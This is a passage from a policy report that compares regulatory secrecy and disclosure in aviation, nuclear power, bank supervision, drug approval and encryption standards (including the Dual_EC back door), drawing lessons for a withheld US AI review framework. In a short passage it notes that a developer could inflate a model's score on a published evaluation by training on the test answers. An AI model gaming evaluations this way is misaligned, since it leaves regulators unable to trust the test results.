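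Judges do order agencies to redo inadequate responses to records requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in *Lenz v. CIA* concerns a request for records about a 1962 raid on a businessman's companies in the Philippines. In September 2024, the court largely rejected the CIA's request for judgment in its favour and ordered the agency to redo its release of records and update its index to justify the remaining redactions. The case had begun in 2020, and both sides then filed new motions, so even a successful challenge can take years to produce a document.

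Faster relief is possible but uncertain. FOIA Advisor reports that in April 2026 a Washington judge refused a preliminary injunction to a group seeking documents used to train the officials who had redacted the Epstein files. In another case that year, a New York judge enforced a schedule for releasing records even though a partial government shutdown had interrupted the agency's work. The agencies have already answered Protect Democracy's request, so a firm schedule would help the group only if the court also rejected the exemptions.

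The court's powers under FOIA cover only the agency's records. It cannot rewrite the framework, suspend the reviews, choose different trusted partners or require officials to write a new explanation. It also cannot use FOIA to make a private developer hand over its notes of the August briefing. The appeals court in Washington has held that the usual FOIA remedy is to give records to the person who sued, rather than to make the agency publish them. That limit would hardly matter here, since Protect Democracy would publish the framework itself. A more serious risk is that officials revise the framework during the litigation. The nonprofit could then win the seven-page version from July 2026 but have to file a new request for the rules in use by that time.

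## Precedents in aviation, nuclear power and banking

When news broke in August that the White House would withhold the framework, critics compared the decision with how governments regulate older industries. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that a bank's outside auditors need to understand how regulators define violations. Carson is right about banking rules, which are public, but examiners also give each bank a rating that it may not reveal, even to its shareholders.

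Aviation and nuclear power combine openness and secrecy in their own ways. The table shows how US practice treats the five objects of secrecy.

| Object | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Public comment on new rules; private meetings about a particular aircraft | Mostly open meetings with the regulator; closed meetings among operators | Public comment on new rules; private talks with examiners |
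| Rules | Public | Public, except the industry body's own standards | Public |
| Thresholds and tests | Mostly public | Public for safety; partly secret for attacks on plants | Public rating criteria; stress-test models largely secret until 2025 |
| Participants | Companies public; names removed from incident reports | Public | Public |
| Information and results | Accident reports public; design data and volunteered airline data confidential | Regulator's safety findings public; industry ratings and security details confidential | Stress-test results public; ratings confidential |

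### Incident reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

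The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, and the space agency NASA responded by starting the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it to report anything they think compromised safety, including their own mistakes. They report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names of people and companies and other identifying details from the reports. It also sends reporters back the strip of the form that carries their name, so it keeps no record of who wrote in. Anyone can search the anonymous reports in a public database.

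People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within 10 days. Under the further conditions in NASA (2021), the FAA must not have found another violation by the same person in the previous five years, and the incident must not reveal a lack of competence. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify either. The FAA reimburses NASA for running the system, but NASA pays for the director, which NASA (2017) describes as a way to assure independence and confidentiality.

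By March 2012 the system had received a million reports. Its director, Linda Connell, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that it had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation between pilots during critical stages of a flight. Connell is not a neutral judge of her own programme, but people in aviation were sending in more than 60,000 reports a year, which they would have been unlikely to do if they expected NASA to expose them.

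Because reporting to the system is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often something goes wrong. Passengers cannot use the database to find a safe airline, because NASA removes the airlines' names. NASA says the system is not meant for whistleblowing or enforcement. Other bodies do that work. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents and names the airline in its published findings.

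### What airlines volunteer and what the FAA publishes

Airlines also give the FAA data that no rule requires, such as recordings from routine flights that show how often pilots approach a runway too fast. A newspaper could use such data to rank airlines, and an airline that expected this might stop sharing the data, or even stop collecting it. Congress therefore restricted its release. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* forbids the FAA to disclose volunteered safety or security information if its administrator finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering such information, that receiving it helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

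The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put this protection into the agency's own regulations. A later version of the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, explicitly refers to FOIA and also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA. Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, bars public release of specific kinds of voluntary reports and data.

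These laws work through Exemption 3 of FOIA, which the government has also claimed for the AI framework. But they protect what airlines tell the FAA and do not let the FAA hide the standards it applies to aircraft. The FAA publishes its airworthiness standards in the Code of Federal Regulations and normally invites comments before changing them. When a new design has a feature the standards do not cover, the FAA writes and publishes special conditions for that design. A company planning its first airliner can therefore read the same rules that Boeing must follow.

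### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that much can go wrong out of public view even when the rules are public. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes the role of software called MCAS in both crashes.

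MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up.

The day before, the same aircraft had developed the same fault. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, identified the problem, and the crew regained control by flipping two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful thing the previous crew had learned.

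Neither crew's manual explained MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to let it leave the software out, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one.

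The committee also found that Boeing had held back the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about the result were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, because the agency authorises company staff to check designs on its behalf. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a culture of concealment and conflicted representation among the report's main themes.

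The FAA also kept some of its own knowledge from the public. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

Public rules made the 737 MAX crashes easier to learn from, though they did not prevent them. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair. If the regulations had been secret, outsiders could not have told whether the rules were bad or someone had broken them.

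The case is weaker evidence against commercial secrecy in general. The committee also blamed design errors, production pressure and regulatory capture, and the most damaging secrets were those Boeing kept from the regulator. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad test result from the government, whether or not the US framework was public.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the repair. The passenger group Flyers Rights asked for the documents Boeing had submitted to get the MAX flying again, so that independent experts could examine them. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington let the FAA withhold them as confidential commercial information, although the agency's leaders had promised transparency. The public could read the standards the repaired aircraft had to meet, but not the engineering evidence that it met them.

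### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, also followed a missed warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. When a valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

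The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. One of its jobs was to tell each plant about problems at the others. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shares such information too, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* points out that INPO also circulates solutions that have worked.

INPO evaluates each plant roughly every two years. A team of its staff and experienced people from other operators spends about two weeks at the plant, watches employees work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the report to the operator's managers but does not publish it.

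*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO put pressure on nuclear companies in private. Their chief executives met once a year behind closed doors, where INPO's president told them how the plants had done. Executives who had ignored a private report found it harder to do so in front of their colleagues. Those colleagues had good reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. US law also makes the owners of all large reactors share the cost of compensation if the damages from an accident at one reactor exceed its own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

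Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the plant's owner that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's private influence depended on the NRC, which could close a plant if persuasion failed.

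A 1992 court decision helped INPO keep its reports private. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had used FOIA to ask the NRC for INPO's reports on plant incidents. INPO had given the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency did not release them. The appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold them because INPO would not normally make that kind of information public.

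### What the nuclear regulator publishes

The NRC publishes its safety regulations and most of its inspection reports, and normally lets the public observe its meetings with operators. Since 2000 it has also given each reactor colour-coded scores, from green to red, on a set of performance indicators. One indicator counts sudden unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and a reactor with more than three loses its green score. The NRC also publishes a table showing how it tightens supervision as a plant's results get worse. Operators, neighbours and investors can therefore see the threshold in advance and check whether a plant has crossed it.

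This division of labour emerged only after some debate. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* contrasts two articles that followed the accident. Nunzio Palladino, who chaired the NRC in the early 1980s, examined how the NRC and INPO could both make stringent demands on the industry. Clark, writing from the operators' side, accepted regulation but warned that the NRC "should not try to manage our business".

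### Whether confidential evaluation made plants safer

US plants improved greatly after INPO was created. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. A plant with fewer unplanned shutdowns is probably under better control, but output measures reliability more directly than safety.

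It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every US nuclear operator joined and researchers have no comparable group outside it. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators rebuilt their training programmes, and some weak plants closed. Later gains also had other causes. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors' output rose by about 10% after states opened electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought up the plants. Nobody has a good estimate of what would have happened if INPO had published its ratings.

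In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin layer of stainless steel held back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO's private evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had drafted an order in 2001 to shut the plant for inspection, but let it run longer partly because of the cost to its owner.

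### Plant security after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC became much more secretive about security. It took its whole website offline that October and restored it in stages after reviewing the contents. In 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections. Withholding these results was easier to justify than hiding a safety rule, because a report describing a blind spot in a plant's cameras could help an attacker until the plant fixed it.

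The NRC keeps only part of its security framework secret. Its regulations describe in general terms the attackers a plant must resist, including well-trained groups with inside help, vehicle bombs and computer attacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. When the NRC revised this regulation, it published the general version for comment. In 2006 it also resumed publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports, without details that an attacker could use. Congress gets an annual report, and its unclassified version summarises the results of mock attacks.

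Security secrecy could still hide safety failures from the public. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a factory in Tennessee that made fuel for the US Navy. In the wrong place, the liquid could have started a nuclear chain reaction and endangered workers. The NRC kept the accident from the public, including people living nearby, for more than a year under a 2004 policy of withholding documents about the factory, which was meant to keep information from terrorists. The NRC changed the policy after a report to Congress revealed the leak and members objected.

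### Confidential bank ratings

US bank supervisors keep their ratings of banks secret but publish the results of the Federal Reserve's stress tests. The Fed planned to test 32 banks in 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026).

The ratings follow a system called CAMELS, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strongest) to 5. Manatt's *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* describes the overall rating as a confidential summary that influences how often examiners visit and how quickly regulators consider a bank's applications. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives* (2026) explains that a poor rating can also stop a bank from merging or opening branches.

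The usual reason for keeping bank ratings secret is the risk of a bank run. If the public learned that a bank had a rating of 4, depositors might all withdraw their money, and a bank with fixable problems could collapse. Banks may also speak more openly to examiners whose conclusions stay confidential. Regulators keep only each bank's result secret and publish the criteria. In May 2026 they proposed the first full revision since 1996 and published the text for comment, and Bloomberg Tax's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) reported the plan the same day.

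Confidential supervision can also hide how little the supervisors are achieving. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors had not known about them. Seven weeks later, the Fed published this figure in a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, and released many of the examiners' letters with it. The review criticised the supervisors for acting too slowly. Earlier publication might have forced the supervisors to act, or it might have started the run sooner.

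### The dispute over stress tests

The Fed began stress-testing large banks during the financial crisis of 2007–09. It sets out a hypothetical severe recession, with figures for variables such as unemployment and house prices, and uses its own models to project each bank's losses. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-weighted assets and would fall to 9% in that recession. The fall of 3 percentage points largely determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which is the extra capital it must hold.

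The Fed published the recession scenario for its stress tests and each bank's results, but for years it gave only partial descriptions of the models. It feared that banks would use fuller descriptions to lower their measured risk without lowering their real risk. Suppose the model projects that two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but the kind that pays more interest would really lose 8%. A bank that discovered this could move $10 billion from the safer kind to the riskier one. Its real losses on that money would rise from $400 million to $800 million, while the test would still project $400 million.

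Banks objected to the secrecy because the Fed's models helped determine a binding requirement worth billions of dollars, yet banks could neither read the models in full nor comment on them. In December 2024 industry groups sued the Fed to demand more openness and a say in the process. Some of the most powerful companies in the country were thus making a version of the objection to secret law. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that both sides later asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared to disclose its models.

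ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported that the Fed's board voted 6–1 on 24 October 2025 to propose the change. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register as the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It covered the models' equations, variables and assumptions and the reasons behind them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, supported the change but regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

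Barr, who had stayed on the board, cast the vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that banks would shift towards assets whose risks the models underestimated, and might temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. If many banks bought the same favoured assets, the test could create a new danger to the whole system.

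Barr also expected the comment process to weaken the test over time. Banks would object to any part of a model that raised their capital requirement and keep quiet about parts that were too lenient. Yearly consultation would slow the updates needed to keep up with new products. If publication turned out to be a mistake, the Fed could not "un-disclose" the models. Barr thought the Fed should have asked for comments on the idea of disclosure before releasing the details.

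The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US mortgage companies, supports part of this case. Their regulator published its stress-test model in 2001 after public comment. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the model's main estimates, which became badly out of date as mortgages grew riskier. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took control of them in 2008. This is better evidence that a model can become outdated than that companies will game it, and a secret model could also become outdated if the regulator neglected it.

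The Fed can limit gaming by testing a bank's balance sheet from a date before the scenario comes out, so that the bank cannot rearrange its assets to suit the scenario. The 2025 proposal would move that date from 31 December to 30 September, ahead of the autumn consultation on the next year's scenarios. This does less to stop a bank from exploiting the published models, because they change little from year to year.

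In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that the freeze left requirements outdated and was an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

The board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will now invite comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. By early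 December the industry groups had asked the court to dismiss their own lawsuit, according to ABA Banking Journal.

It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming. All the large banks passed the 2026 test and then paid out record sums to shareholders, but they had little reason to manipulate that year's results because their buffers were frozen. Better evidence should come once results from the published models affect how much capital banks must hold.

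PwC reports that Barr proposed setting the capital buffer through ordinary regulation instead of the stress test, with extra requirements for particular banks where necessary. The Fed could then have kept changing the test to look for new dangers. Banks would have had less reason to complain about secret models, because the models would no longer have set the standard requirement.

### Which features carry over to AI

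The same choice arises for the NSA's classified benchmark. A developer loses little by not knowing the exact threshold if officials use the score only to decide where to look more closely, but it has a stronger claim to know how they reach the score if they use it to decide whether to delay a product for weeks. The benchmark's tasks are harder to publish than the Fed's models, because a bank must move billions of dollars to exploit one of those models, while a developer might need only to add some published answers to its training data.

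A system like aviation's incident reporting could work well for employees of AI developers. An engineer who accidentally gave a model too much access might report it sooner if the report went to a neutral body that removed the engineer's name. But the FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has the power to punish them. An AI engineer has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so a similar system would need to protect engineers against dismissal.

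Hiding the company's name would also be harder in AI than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so an anonymous report could come from any of them. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and even an anonymous report of July's attack on Hugging Face would have identified OpenAI. Having so few companies would also weaken INPO's method. More than 50 companies ran US nuclear plants when INPO started, and few of them competed for the same customers because most had local monopolies. They could share a better way to run a plant without losing business. AI developers compete directly, and one developer's security failure might send customers to another.

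INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a standards body without government oversight, and no US agency has a general statutory power to license frontier models. The government's export controls can badly damage a developer, as Anthropic found in June, but Congress did not design them to enforce a safety standard. An industry body could therefore inspect its members in private but have no regulator to turn to if one of them ignored it.

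Mature standards are the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. The FAA and the NRC had decades to learn which failures matter, and most aircraft and reactors change slowly. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a detailed rule that took two years of public comment might arrive too late. This is a good reason to keep AI rules short and easy to revise, but it does little to justify keeping them secret. Engineers outside the negotiations could help find mistakes in a new standard, and officials can publish each revision as soon as they start to use it.

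## Precedents in medicines and encryption

Medicines regulators and the bodies that set encryption standards used to keep more secret than they do now. Critics persuaded both to open up in part. Outsiders then learned that the secrecy had hidden many disappointing drug trials and a probable back door in one encryption standard, but nothing improper in another.

### Public standards and private trial data

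A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States can find out what it has to prove, because the law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on the trials it expects. But for decades American and European regulators treated much of the data from those trials as the company's trade secrets. Doctors relied mainly on medical journals, and companies had a lot of influence over which trials appeared there.

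In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured how far this misled doctors. Companies must report all their main trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, so the agency's files include the failures. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the results:

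| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Doctors could read published articles on 51 of the antidepressant trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials, including unpublished ones, to be positive. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, but the published trials made their advantage look 32% larger than it was.

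The distortion also varied between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* used the same trials and found that switching from published to FDA data cut fluoxetine's (Prozac's) apparent benefit by 10% and nefazodone's by 41%. A doctor who relied on journals to compare the two drugs could therefore have been misled.

The FDA's own disclosures had gaps too. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used FOIA to request the agency's reviews of six antidepressants. The files they received lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials that failed to show a significant benefit.

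Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by about half as much. Rules introduced in the meantime had required companies to register trials publicly from 2005 and, under a 2007 law, to report the results.

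The trials in the 2022 study are consistent with the idea that registration helped get negative results published. All eight negative trials with a registry number were published in a journal, although two of the reports were misleading. Of the seven negative trials without a number, six were never published. However, the unregistered trials may just have been older, and the sample is small, covering only four drugs of one type.

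### The European Medicines Agency's change of policy

In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, sided with the researchers in 2010, and the EMA began to release such reports on request.

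In 2014 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request. The first reports appeared in October 2016. Companies could propose redactions, but the EMA decided whether to accept them.

The EMA suspended most of this work in December 2018. Brexit had forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, it was losing staff, and checking thousands of pages for patients' details and trade secrets takes many people. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines during the pandemic, and resumed publication in September 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances. In the meantime, the public still had a right to request reports but could not count on finding them online. An AI testing body that promised to publish its results would also need staff to prepare them for release.

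### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The FDA traditionally kept letters about unapproved drugs confidential, so the company could describe the rejection in its own words. A 2015 analysis by FDA staff found that companies left out about 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns when they announced a rejection, according to MedPath's *FDA Publishes Over 200 Drug Rejection Letters in Historic Transparency Initiative*. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its announcement.

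In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters, or rejection letters, into a public database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) pointed out that all of them concerned drugs the agency later approved and that it had already published most of them elsewhere, so the change was smaller than it sounded. In September, the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* noted that the agency had blacked out much of the text.

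The FDA argues on its database page, *Complete Response Letters*, that the letters help other developers avoid common mistakes and restore public trust in the agency's decisions. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing them. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, feared that the new practice might still break the FDA's own disclosure rules.

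In April 2026, the FDA stopped posting letters after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy, Fierce Biotech reported. The company's lawyers wanted the FDA to involve drug makers more and to redact all confidential information. The agency posted 14 more letters in July, days after it confirmed the pause. It has proposed a rule that would give it firmer authority to publish, and its former commissioner asked Congress to write that authority into law.

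### Whether disclosure harmed the companies

Nobody seems to have measured whether publication has cost drug companies sales or discouraged research. The best evidence comes from disputes in which companies had to specify the harm they feared. PTC Therapeutics sued to stop the EMA from releasing a trial report on its muscular dystrophy drug. The EU's highest court ruled against it in January 2020 because the company had not explained how releasing particular passages would damage its interests.

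The European Medicines Agency reports that in the first year of its publication policy, it published about 1.3 million pages and accepted commercial redactions on roughly one page in 10,000. The agency considered very little of this material secret, though companies might have judged differently.

The law firm Debevoise identified a different drawback in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026). Investors can now compare a company's account of a rejection with the FDA's letter and cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. An honest company may have to defend itself over a difference in wording, but the same comparison makes it harder to mislead investors.

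Drug companies also have protection that AI developers lack. Patents stop rivals from copying a medicine for years, and American and European law separately limits when a rival can rely on the original company's trial data to get its own version approved. A developer's training methods may have no protection except secrecy, so a regulator could do more damage by publishing them than the EMA did by publishing a trial report.

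### What drug trials suggest for AI tests

Medicines are a strong precedent for publishing the rules of an AI review, since drug companies invest billions of dollars under standards their competitors can also read. They are most useful, though, as a precedent for publishing test results. Some of what the public knows about CAISI's evaluations comes from developers who chose to describe the flaws they had fixed. Those accounts may be accurate and still unrepresentative, as the published antidepressant trials were. Even a list of completed tests, released once each model was on sale, would let outsiders count the results that had not been published.

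The list would be less informative than a trial registry if developers could choose which models to submit. Turner could use the FDA's files for comparison only because companies had to report their failures. Under a voluntary framework, the government's own files may be selective.

Test methods are harder to publish for AI than for medicines, because a developer could train its model on the tasks in a published hacking test. A drug company can announce exactly how it will measure patients' depression without changing how well the pill works. Trial results also stay useful for longer, because the molecule stays the same, whereas a developer may update its model a month after the test.

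### An open contest for a cipher

The US government's first public encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, was developed partly in secret. IBM designed the cipher with advice from the NSA and did not disclose how it had chosen the tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, and complained that the keys were too short.

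The critics were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the method in the 1970s, strengthened the tables against it, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. The critics were right about the keys, however, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that could find a DES key in under three days.

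NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public. In 1997 it published its requirements and invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs. It accepted 15 candidates. The competing teams and other experts tried to break them and presented their attacks at open conferences, and NIST narrowed the field to five. In October 2000 it picked a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a report explaining why. By 2005 the NSA had put AES on its list of algorithms for protecting classified government communications.

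Open review can still miss flaws for a long time. HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic's model attacked in July 2026, had survived two years of expert scrutiny as a candidate US standard. But because it was only a candidate, nobody depended on it, and its designers could withdraw it.

### The Dual_EC random number generator

In June 2006, while the public still admired the AES contest, NIST approved a very different kind of standard, one for generating random numbers. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. Computers usually make them by stretching a little true randomness into a long sequence, using a secret internal number called the state. The standard contained four methods of doing this, one of which was Dual_EC.

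Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together, so that a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. If the current state is *s*, the generator does two things:

1. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

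Working backwards from *sQ* to *s* was thought to be infeasible, but whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could use one output to recover the full point *sQ*, trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and then multiply it by *d*. The result, *dsQ*, equals *sP*, which gives the next state and therefore every later output. The numbers would remain unpredictable to anyone without *d*.

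The NSA supplied the points. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), a paper by three critics of the agency, traces what happened next from documents that others had obtained under FOIA. In October 2004 a NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, asked where one of them, *Q*, came from. A colleague outside NIST replied that it could have been generated in an open way, which would have made a back door much harder to create, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

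Dual_EC was far slower than the alternatives, and academics had shown that its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how a back door could work. NIST kept the standard, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret number needed to use the back door. Users could generate their own points, but then their products could not get official certification.

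In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the back door. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA said it would never take money to weaken its customers' security. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) write in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that RSA's business staff had negotiated the deal without the company's cryptographers.

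No one outside the NSA is known to have *d*, so researchers tested an attack by replacing the standard points with a pair whose secret number they knew. Against one version of RSA's software, they recovered the generator's state from a single encrypted web connection in under three seconds.

NIST's Dual_EC standard was public, and the NSA withheld only the origin of one number. Shumow and Ferguson could therefore find the problem, but without knowing the number's origin they could not prove that anyone held the key, so NIST could dismiss their warning for six years.

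### What NIST changed

NIST advised against using Dual_EC in September 2013 and removed it in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST also asked outside experts to review how it made standards. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) recommended more openness, more technical staff and, where appropriate, open competitions. It advised that NIST could still consult the NSA but had to be able to assess and reject the agency's advice.

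Expertise mattered as much as openness. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that reviewers thought NIST had trusted the NSA too much and lacked specialists in some areas. In a draft of a related standard, Kelsey had noted that one passage on the mathematics was at the limit of his competence and asked others for help, including "one of the NSA guys".

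NIST (2016) then adopted written principles, committing to document where its standards come from, release each one as a draft for public comment, and never knowingly conceal a security property. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, Lange had asked NIST to also name every contributor and their employer, because earlier standards had thanked NSA staff without explaining what they did.

The review covered NIST's procedures but not the NSA's. This matters for AI because the NSA director can set the threshold for covered frontier models without consulting NIST.

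### The unexplained seeds

The NSA had also supplied the elliptic curves for a more important standard. In 1997 mathematicians announced that one rare type of curve was easy to break. A standards committee worried that other weak types might exist and decided to use random curves, which were unlikely to belong to one. Checking that a random curve was suitable took a lot of computation at the time, and the NSA's representative offered to do it.

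To show that it had not hand-picked the curves, the NSA generated each one from a starting number, or seed. It ran the seed through SHA-1, a function that scrambles its input and is very hard to reverse, and used the output to define the curve. Anyone could repeat the calculation. NIST published the curves and seeds in 2000, and one of the curves, P-256, came to protect much of the web.

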